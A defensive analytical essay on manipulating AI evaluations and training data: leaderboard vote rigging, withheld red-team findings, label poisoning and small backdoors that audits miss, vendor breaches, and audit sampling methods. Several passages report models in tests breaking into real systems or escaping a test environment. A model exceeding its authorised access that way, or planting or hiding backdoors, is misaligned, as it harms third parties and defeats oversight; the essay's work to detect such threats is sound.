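Suppose a new model and an equally good rival each win 500 of 1,000 comparisons. If an attacker turns 30 of the new model's losses into wins, its win rate rises to 53% and its Elo lead rises from zero to 400 × log10(0.53 / 0.47), or about 21 points. Those 30 changes are 3% of all comparisons and 6% of the new model's losses. Altering only 3% of the losses would produce a win rate of 51.5% and a lead of about 10 points.

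More comparisons reduce random error, but they also make a false result look more reliable. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone moves the win rate of two equal models by up to three points either way in 95% of evaluations, so a careful client might not trust the result. With 10,000, chance moves it by only about one point. If the attacker still alters 3% of the comparisons, the client will conclude with great confidence that the new model is better.

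### Votes on public leaderboards

Researchers have studied this kind of manipulation on public leaderboards, especially Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the vote to update its ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an anonymous answer, and so could vote for that model whenever it appeared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also used votes on pairs that didn't include the target model, because a model's rating depends partly on how its rivals do against one another. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann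 and colleagues, 2026) tested similar votes on a smaller dataset. All three studies simulated the attacks on past votes and did not alter the live rankings.

| Study | Votes in the dataset | Manipulated votes | Effect on the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | Fewer than 1,000 | One place up or down |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 3,127 | From fifth place to first |
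| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 | About ten places up on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Under 2% of the total | Two or three places up for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Over 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places up |

The counts are not directly comparable because Huang and colleagues counted only votes on pairs that included the chosen model, while Min and colleagues counted every vote the attacker cast. In Huang and colleagues' study, the 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first were about 0.2% of the whole dataset, but equal to 6.6% of the votes that model already had. To be shown the model often enough to cast those votes, the attacker would have had to enter about 206,000 prompts. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

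Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly linearly with the size of its dataset. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher-rated ones were the easiest to move up, since a small gain in points took them past several others.

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on a site without defences would cost about $440. Logins, limits on each account and CAPTCHAs raise the cost because the attacker then needs more accounts or must pay for each vote. Chatbot Arena already had some of these protections and was adding others. Its operators told the researchers that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

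Statistical defences had mixed results. In the simulations, comparing a voter's choices with those of ordinary users exposed crude attackers, but not those who imitated ordinary users well. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made the imitators easier to catch, but also misleads other readers. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. They also tried discarding votes against a clear favourite, but the two best strategies still gained six or seven places under the strictest setting, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient. This filter also discards honest votes for an underdog.

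An attacker may not need false votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which the model did well against its rivals, and every added vote reflected a real preference. They suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and giving each group equal weight.

### How a vendor's private panel differs

Most of the defences of a public leaderboard don't work against a compromised vendor, because its annotators have legitimate accounts and the client has paid for their votes. On Chatbot Arena, any given model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, according to Min and colleagues, while in a private test of a new model against an old one, it appears in all of them. The vendor's panel is also much smaller, with no crowd of unrelated voters to dilute altered votes. To raise a model's win rate by three percentage points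 in 2,000 comparisons, a manager would have to alter 60 votes.

The client has some advantages over the operator of a public site. It can supply the prompts, show the answers in random order under neutral labels and record the votes in its own software. The manager then can't just edit a results file, and has to find out which model wrote each answer and get annotators to vote accordingly. Neutral labels offer limited protection if people can recognise a model's style. But Huang and colleagues could collect many answers from each model in advance, which a vendor can't do with an unreleased model unless it has already worked with that model or a closely related one.

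A vendor that chooses the prompts could raise the score even if the panel is honest. In another invented example, the new model wins 60% of comparisons on programming and 45% on everything else. If a third of the prompts are about programming, it wins 50% overall. If half are, it wins 52.5%, which raises its score by about 17 Elo points. The client should set the mix of subjects before the evaluation and check the win rate for each subject.

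A second panel from another firm can reveal a difference, but this is expensive because it takes many comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the client needs about 4,400 comparisons from each panel. If both panels judge the same pairs of answers and individual judgements match 73% of the time, about 2,400 pairs are enough, because neither panel gets harder pairs than the other. The client could not tell from a gap alone which panel was wrong, and the two firms may simply have recruited people with different tastes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowdworkers rated generated text very differently from school teachers.

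### Findings missing from a red-team report

The client can count missing comparisons because it knows how many it ordered, but it does not know how many flaws a red team should find. If the team finds 30 and reports 29, the report looks complete, and the client has no record of the missing flaw to check. Leaving out a finding also takes less work than altering 60 votes.

A finding missing from a vendor's report is weak evidence of dishonesty, because careful teams overlook serious problems too. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a test. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity", meaning behaviour so far from what the company intended.

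Tests with a fixed list of prompts are easier to check than open-ended red-teaming. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best-performing models. Anyone with the prompts and the same version of the model can repeat such a test and compare the percentages. Open-ended red-teaming is still necessary because a fixed list contains only attacks people have already thought of.

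The client can also keep its own transcripts. If the red team works on the client's servers, the client can search the conversations for dangerous answers that the report doesn't mention. This can expose a withheld finding if the team first discovered the flaw on those servers and somebody reads the right conversation.

### Planting known flaws

The client can test the red team more directly by giving it a version of the model with planted flaws. In a hypothetical test, the client plants 20 flaws, and the team reports 14 of them along with 35 others. If the real flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the team has reported about 70% of the real flaws. The model would then have about 50 real flaws, and about 15 of them would be missing from the report.

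This estimate covers both flaws that nobody found and flaws that somebody withheld, and the test cannot separate the two. A team that honestly finds 70% of planted flaws will usually report between 10 and 18 of the 20. If a manager removes one finding in ten, the expected number falls from 14 to 12.6, which is still within that range. The client should therefore include a few flaws that no competent team could miss, and ask for an explanation if the vendor doesn't report one of them.

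Planted flaws are least useful against the most worrying attacker, one who put a backdoor in the training data and wants to hide it. That attacker can report every flaw the client planted and omit only the backdoor. The client can also plant a similar backdoor, but the vendor may miss it just because such backdoors are hard to find, as they were for the auditors in *Phantom Transfer*.

The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones and be new each time, for the same reasons that gold items do. The client must keep the altered model separate from the one it plans to release.

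### Comparing two independent teams

When two red teams work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. If few do, the lake must contain many more fish than were caught.

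Suppose the first red team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, then its own 40 flaws imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams' findings overlap on only 12 flaws. A common approximation gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130 for the total number of flaws.

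The estimate depends on both teams testing the same version of the model and on the client recognising when two reports describe the same flaw. One team's discoveries must not influence the other's, so the teams can't share notes and probably can't share a subcontractor. The flaws also have to be about equally easy to find.

That last assumption is rarely true. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard to find. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, so each reports 30 flaws. On average, 18 flaws appear in both reports, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula then gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, so the client would believe the model has half as many flaws as it does.

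Testing the same version can also be difficult in practice. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed this. AISI could not verify the fix because it could not properly test the final configuration.

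Withholding findings can raise the estimate, lower it, or leave it unchanged. In the next table, the first team's 40 flaws stay the same and only the second team's report changes.

| What the second team does | Flaws it reports | Flaws in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Withholds a random third | 20 | 8 | 100 |
| Withholds half of the flaws that only it found | 21 | 12 | 70 |
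| Withholds half of the flaws that both teams found | 24 | 6 | 160 |

Random withholding has no effect on average, because it changes the formula's inputs in the same way as being less thorough. The third case is the most dangerous because it makes the model seem safer. The second team could cause it without knowing anything about the other team's work, by withholding flaws that are hard for outsiders to find. A single withheld backdoor hardly affects any of these totals.

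The client can learn more by comparing the kinds of flaw that each team reports. The second team found 12 of the 40 flaws the first team found, or 30%. If ten of the 40 involve one company and the second team reported none of them, the probability of missing all ten by chance is 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if the 40 flaws fall into four groups of ten, there is about an 11% chance that the second team will miss at least one whole group by chance. The client should ask about such a gap, but the second team may have had no specialist in that subject.

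### One supplier's fault at four laboratories

In 2026, an accident at Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests how well unreleased models can hack, affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular is not an annotation vendor, and the companies' statements describe mistakes, not sabotage. But its clients relied on a shared supplier, much as an annotation vendor's clients do.

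Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In four of the six, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

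The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic checked its own transcripts in late July. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of hacking that the exercises called for, which made the unauthorised attacks harder to spot.

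Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings three days later. OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular had notified it on 29 July. One of OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta confirmed its own case to Fortune that week. Google was the last to disclose, in September, although *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four laboratories in late July.

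For weeks, outsiders could not tell how widespread the fault was. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to give details when asked in early August whether the fault had affected other clients. The company's later account did not give the total number of incidents either, as The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes. Irregular attributed the issue to a "single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the real company's name, since its account focuses on that one. Its chief executive later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

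These incidents are separate from the attack that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In that attack, models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas at Irregular the connection was already open. The only link is that the Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its transcripts.

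Two laboratories that get the same result from the same supplier's test environment have not confirmed it independently, because one fault could affect both. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, recommends that suppliers keep a dated record of the exact configuration behind every run. They should also have to notify every client whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if they discovered the fault during another client's test. The same contract terms would suit human evaluations. If a vendor found that a manager had altered one client's comparisons, it would have to tell every other client whose evaluations that manager had handled.

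## Who might compromise a vendor and why

The faulty test environment at Irregular was an accident. To compromise an annotation vendor on purpose, someone needs a motive, a way in and a reason not to use an easier method. There are almost no known cases, so the table roughly assesses the main candidates by what each could gain.

| Who | Likely aim | Access needed | Cost of discovery | Easier alternative |
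|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Bias on chosen subjects, or a backdoor for later use | A recruited manager or an intruder in the database | Low if it can deny involvement | Publishing text that models will learn from |
| A rival developer or conflicted owner | A worse competing model, or knowledge of a competitor's plans | Ownership or a bribed manager | Lawsuits, prosecution, lost customers | Learning the plans without touching the data |
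| Criminals | Money | Stolen passwords | Prison, if the police can reach them | Stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| An insider with a grievance or cause | Revenge or protest | The insider's own position | Dismissal, possibly prosecution | Leaking documents to a journalist |
| A manager who fakes work | Payment for work nobody did | Control of the records | The contract, possibly fraud charges | Delivering honest but mediocre work |

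### States

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), ranks states as the most capable attackers. It describes them as patient and able to deny involvement by working through contractors or criminals. It also lists "outsourced labeling farms and compromised vendors" among the possible ways in.

But the state campaign it describes in most detail used the open web. The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, set up more than 180 fake news sites. More than 1,900 links to them appeared in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Hershkovitz concludes that the operation successfully poisons training data. The links show that developers could have collected the material, but not how much it changed any model.

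Poisoning the web does not require access to any company. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. They worked with stored copies of pages, so they didn't post anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

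0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage.

Web poisoning is imprecise, however, and later training can weaken it. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them on clean example conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A vendor's demonstrations and preference data enter at this later stage, so a state that wanted a precise and lasting effect might find compromising a vendor worth the extra trouble. It would still have to find out which vendor and project supplied data for the model it wanted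 to influence, and code names make that harder.

### Rivals and owners

Hershkovitz writes that firms may try to damage a competitor's models through contractors or data vendors, but gives no example. A firm that did this would take a considerable legal risk for an uncertain result. It could gain more from learning what data a competitor buys, since this reveals what the competitor plans to improve.

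Clients had this fear in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it said it had begun to cut back before the deal. Scale insisted that it remained independent.

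According to Reuters, Meta's competitors worried that working with Scale could expose their research priorities and plans, not that their labels would be poisoned. That seems sensible, because an owner that sabotaged customers' data would risk destroying a business it had just paid billions for, whereas it might learn about their projects without leaving a trace. Still, the change of ownership affects both risks, and a client that checks who owns a vendor only when signing the contract could miss it.

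### Insiders and impostors

Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause obvious damage, from insiders recruited by a state, rival or criminal group to plant subtle, lasting faults. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answers fits the first description. Such a person needs no special access and may have little to lose if the job is about to end.

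A recruited operations manager is a more serious threat than a recruited annotator, because one manager can do as much damage as dozens of annotators. Recruiting a manager may also be cheaper than recruiting a group of annotators, and each annotator an outsider tries to bribe might refuse and report it.

An outsider can also get hired under a false name. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers pose as Americans. According to the US Department of Justice, the workers obtained remote jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. They mainly wanted the wages. Nothing in the case suggests they altered training data, but the case shows that a state can place many people in remote jobs without employers noticing.

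Annotation platforms are vulnerable to the same trick. People already buy and sell approved annotator accounts, against the platforms' rules. Most buyers want paid work they could not get under their own names or from their own countries, but an adversary could buy accounts too.

Hershkovitz argues that 3% to 5% of annotators working together could significantly alter a model's behaviour. This is most plausible when only one person labels each item. If several randomly assigned annotators voted on each item, the others would outvote such a small group nearly every time. One impostor hired as a software engineer could do much more harm, because engineers may have access to the database. The North Korean workers typically sought such technical jobs, so a vendor should check the identities of its remote engineers at least as carefully as those of its annotators.

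### Managers who fake work for profit

A dishonest manager may fake judgements just to save money, with no interest in the model. Suppose a vendor pays annotators $5 for each of 120,000 judgements. A manager who has a chatbot produce 30% of them saves nearly $180,000 in wages. This manager already has the necessary access and needs no accomplice outside the firm.

This is probably the most likely kind of deliberate falsification. The motive is ordinary, and contractors in other fields have falsified work they were paid to do, as with the fabricated drug-trial data. Random labels mostly make the training data less useful, while labels from a chatbot also pass on its preferences.

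Fraud for profit is usually easier to detect than sabotage, because a vendor has to fake many labels to save much money. A client that audits 400 items would find about 120 fake ones if the vendor had faked 30% of the order, compared with about two altered ones if a saboteur had changed 0.5%. But fraud can make sabotage easier. A manager who already edits quality reports can hide other changes the same way, and anyone who discovers the fraud can use it for blackmail.

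### Criminals

Ransom is a poor motive for poisoning. A criminal could alter some labels and offer to identify them for a fee, but the client can discard everything from that vendor instead. A client that has not yet trained on the data has little reason to pay more than the cost of replacing it plus the cost of the delay. The criminal has more leverage if the client has already released a model trained on the data, though the client still could not be sure that the criminal had identified every altered label.

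Hershkovitz states that criminal groups now sell "data poisoning-as-a-service", but does not name a seller or a customer. Stealing data is simpler than poisoning it. The thief can prove possession by publishing a sample, and the victim cannot undo the loss by buying new data.

### The Mercor breach

The best-documented attack on an annotation vendor was a theft. It began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to steal login details from a LiteLLM maintainer. The group then published two malicious versions of the library. According to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), this happened on 24 March 2026 and the versions were available for about 40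 minutes. TechInformed reported that the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys and sent them to the attackers.

Mercor was one of the companies that installed it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) says the intruder reportedly got in with a stolen login for Mercor's private network.

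Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have the data and began to auction it. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about that claim when the company first confirmed the incident, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the thieves had also obtained clients' datasets and details of the clients' secret projects. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that TechCrunch examined a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

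On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation was complete. The table compares the earlier claims with what Mercor confirmed that day.

| | Claimed or reported | Confirmed by Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | About 4 terabytes | No figure |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | No mention |
| Contractors | A 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents | Sensitive information on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
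| Clients | Datasets and project details | "Very limited" impact |
| Altered training data | No report | No mention |

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported in early April. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which also reported at least seven class actions against Mercor. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. At that stage, Anthropic had not commented publicly, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure. As with Scale AI, the main worry was confidentiality. The breach could have revealed how the laboratories select data, instruct annotators and train their models, according to The Next Web.

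The business consequences are less clear. In June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. Two weeks later, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) described a breach that "cost it Meta". Both can be true only if Meta had returned by then or Mercor did not count it as a frontier lab. Either way, Mercor was in talks with investors at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation the previous October. A vendor can evidently survive a serious theft, but clients might be less forgiving if they discovered that someone had altered their data.

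### Could the intruder have changed the data?

None of these accounts reports altered training data. But neither of Mercor's June documents states that investigators checked for alterations and found none, so it remains unclear whether any data was altered.

Permission to read data and permission to change it are often separate. A password for a reporting tool may only let its user view records, while an administrator's password usually lets its user change them too. A thief who copies a backup gets every label in it, but editing that copy doesn't affect what the client receives. The malware took whatever credentials it could find, so what the intruder could do depended on which accounts those credentials opened. Mercor has not said publicly which accounts those were.

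What an intruder could change also depends on where annotators work. Mercor says many of its customers use their own platforms, where an intruder in Mercor's systems could not have changed labels without further credentials. But TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects may also use Slack, Airtable and Notion. An intruder with a project manager's login to these tools might be able to edit instructions or post false ones, which honest annotators would then follow on the customer's platform.

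Timing also limits the damage. The intruder could not reach labels that a client had downloaded by 24 March, unless the client later replaced them with a fresh copy. A client could compare its earlier downloads with the vendor's current files and investigate any unexplained difference. It would have no earlier copy of labels that were on the vendor's systems during the six-day intrusion and had not yet reached it, so it would need the vendor's access logs or an audit to check those.

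Stolen data can also help with a later attack. Source code may reveal how a platform assigns tasks and where it stores gold items. Passports and recorded interviews could help an impostor pass as an expert the vendor has already approved. There is no report that anyone has used the Mercor data this way.

An attacker who wants to do more than copy data could use the same route. On 21 October 2026, somebody compromised LiteLLM's release process again. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new malware stole credentials and loaded tools for running the attacker's commands. On a vendor's server, such tools could let the attacker change data as well as steal it.

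States use this route as well. A few days after the LiteLLM attack in March, somebody published malicious versions of axios, another popular software package. Hartman reports that security analysts blamed a suspected North Korean group. The analysts did not know how the group had obtained the necessary login, but one possibility was the credentials TeamPCP had stolen. Passwords that criminals steal for money can therefore end up with a state, so a vendor should not assume that a break-in by ordinary thieves threatens only confidentiality.

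### The record of confirmed cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an annotation vendor deliberately poisoning a client's labels. The INSS memorandum describes four prominent poisoning cases, and none involves a vendor. One is the Pravda network. In another, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. The other two are research demonstrations, one on web-scale datasets and one on models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The memorandum also claims that investigators have traced several recent incidents to state-aligned contractors, but it does not name them, and it cites mainly academic papers and surveys for this claim.

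One explanation is that such attacks are rare. Every candidate in the table has an easier alternative, and few people have both a motive and enough access. Contractors have also told journalists about cheating, biased instructions and exposed documents, so a scheme involving many workers would probably have come out by now.

The other explanation is that nobody notices. A reversed preference label looks like an honest disagreement, and careless work is common enough to hide it. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable, though not necessarily malicious. Even a client that discovered poisoning might dismiss the vendor quietly, because announcing it would cast doubt on the client's own models.

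A simple calculation shows how much the lack of cases can prove. If N attacks have taken place and each has an independent probability q of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them is

(1 − q)^N

If half of all attacks become public, five attacks would have only a 3% chance of all staying secret, so the lack of public cases would be good evidence that there have been very few attacks. If only one attack in 20 becomes public, even 20 attacks would have a 36% chance of all staying secret, and it would take 59 to bring that chance below 5%.

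The true value of q is unknown, but it must be much higher for a scheme in which dozens of workers falsify a tenth of an order than for one person who alters 250 records. The clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that large, crude sabotage by vendors is rare. It provides very little evidence about small backdoors, and a client cannot use it to estimate the probability that its own vendor is compromised.

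## Checking labels with audits the vendor cannot recognise

Gold items and planted flaws have to be in place before the vendor starts work, so the vendor always has some chance of recognising them. The client can avoid this problem by choosing what to check only after the work is finished. An audit of this kind has four steps.

1. The vendor delivers the whole batch, and the client stores a copy that nobody at the vendor can change.
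2. The client draws items at random from that copy.
3. People outside the vendor label those items without seeing the vendor's labels.
4. The client compares the two sets of labels.

The client selects the audit items only after the vendor's annotators have finished, so even an intruder who can read every file at the vendor and the client cannot look up which items the client will check. The attacker's only protection is to alter so few labels that the client will probably miss them in the audit or be unable to tell them from honest disagreement.

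### Drawing the sample

Election officials have a similar problem when they check a random selection of paper ballots against the electronic count. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, explains how to make that selection with a computer. The program expands a short random number, the seed, into a list of ballots to check, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the whole list. Officials should therefore generate the seed only after all results are "irrevocably committed". They should also number the ballots beforehand in an order that nobody can change, and use a new seed for every sample.

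The same rules suit a client that buys labels. If the vendor corrects or replaces a batch after the draw, the client has to draw a new sample. The client must also train on the copy it audited, not on a fresh download from the vendor.

Calandrino and colleagues recommend that several people roll dice in private and combine their numbers into the seed. Nobody can then predict the seed as long as at least one of them is honest and keeps their own numbers secret. In Orange County, California, members of the public help produce the seed with ten-sided dice. The county publishes the seed, and *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains that observers can use it to reproduce the sample. A client and a vendor could also roll dice together. The vendor then couldn't claim that the client had picked the worst items, and an accomplice on the client's staff couldn't steer the audit away from the altered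 ones.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a small audit along these lines. Language models had labelled each task in a cybersecurity benchmark by whether its materials were consistent. After the labels were final, the researchers randomly drew 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of labelling had agreed. Two people independently reviewed each task without seeing the existing labels, and the audit changed two of the 90 labels. The random seed for the draw was 20261112, which looks like a date. Such a seed is harmless when nobody is trying to cheat, but a dishonest vendor might guess it and avoid tampering with the selected tasks.

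### How many items to draw

If a share p of the items is altered, one randomly drawn item is unaltered with probability 1 − p, and n items in a row are all unaltered with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one altered item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, the client needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

This gives 299 items if 1% are altered, about 3,000 if 0.1% are altered and about 60,000 if 0.005% are altered.

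The size of the batch does not appear in the formula, so auditing a million items takes hardly more work than auditing 50,000. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use this fact to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file intact. If the company has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks will reveal the damage more than 99% of the time.

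Batch size does matter when the sample would be a large part of the batch. In the invented order of 40,000 items, 0.005% is two items. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, the client would have to check about 31,000 items.

Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that random checks miss very small amounts of damage. They therefore store files with error-correcting codes, which can repair small losses, so an attacker has to damage many blocks to do any harm. The nearest equivalent for labels is to have several annotators label the same item, which gives much less protection if the vendor decides who labels what.

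### When honest people disagree

Sampling an altered item in an audit helps only if the client can tell that it was altered. The client can realistically do this for questions such as whether a program runs. For preferences, a mismatch between the vendor's label and an outsider's does not prove that the vendor altered the item.

*Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023) reports about 70% agreement between annotators, close to the figure for InstructGPT. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined NVIDIA's smaller order, HelpSteer2, and found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of pairs, even without counting pairs in which everyone saw at most a slight difference.

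People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person had given in response to similar prompts. In one dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these pairs. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts weren't identical. Still, an auditor who relabelled their own honest work could easily find mismatches on a quarter of the items.

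The client therefore has to compare rates of mismatch. Suppose outsiders disagree with honest labels on 25% of items and with the vendor's labels on 27%. The usual formula for the number of items needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 25% and 27%, the client needs about 7,500 items in each group. If it already knew the honest rate precisely from earlier work, one group of about 3,700 would do.

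Even this large audit detects only a large attack. When an attacker reverses a label, outsiders disagree with it 75% of the time instead of 25%, so each reversed label adds half a mismatch on average. A rise of two percentage points in the mismatch rate therefore corresponds to reversing 4% of the labels, or 1,600 of the 40,000 ordered. The next table extends the calculation to smaller attacks.

| Share of labels reversed | Items needed to draw at least one, with 95% probability | Mismatch rate with outsiders | Items needed in each group to detect the rise |
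|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 27% | 7,500 |
| 1% | 299 | 25.5% | 119,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25.05% | 11.8 million |
| 0.005% | 60,000 | 25.0025% | 4.7 billion |

The figure for 0.1% is more than eight times the 1.4 million human comparisons Meta reported for Llama 2, so a random audit of preference data has practically no chance of exposing a small backdoor.

The client can reduce the noise by having five outsiders label each item and using only the items on which all five agree. If honest annotators contradict such a panel on 3% of items, detecting that 1% of labels are reversed takes about 6,000 unanimous items in each group instead of 119,000. But the client pays for five labels on every item, including those it discards, and the discarded items include the close judgements that a careful attacker would choose to alter. Using only strong preferences has the same weakness. *Memory-Aware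 Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences in its tests because slight ones were less consistent, but an attacker could record every false label as a slight preference.

### Sampling where an attack is likely

A client that guesses the target can detect the attack with a far smaller audit. In the earlier example, 400 of the 40,000 items concern one politician, and the attacker reverses 200 of them, or 0.5% of the order. A random audit of the whole order would need about 470,000 items per group to detect this, more than ten times the size of the order. Among the items about the politician, the mismatch rate rises from 25% to 50%, which an audit can detect with about 55 items per group.

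The client has to guess the targeted topic fairly exactly. If it audits politics as a whole, and the order contains 4,000 political items, the 200 reversed labels raise the mismatch rate only from 25% to 27.5%. To detect that increase, the client would need to audit about 4,900 items, which is more than the order contains.

A client that doesn't suspect any particular subject could divide the order into 100 subjects and audit 55 items from each. At a 5% significance level, about five subjects that had not been tampered with would look suspicious by chance. Auditing a fresh sample from each suspicious subject would clear most of these false alarms, but requiring two positive results would also lower the chance of catching a real attack from 80% to 64%.

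OpenAI has sampled by subject to catch ordinary mistakes. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how internal auditors checked outside annotators who labelled harmful text. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a random audit consisted almost entirely of harmless text, and annotators could score very well on it without recognising the dangerous cases. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten items that annotators had labelled as harmful and ten that a model had scored as probably harmful. Samples this small can reveal a misunderstood rule but would miss a few planted labels.

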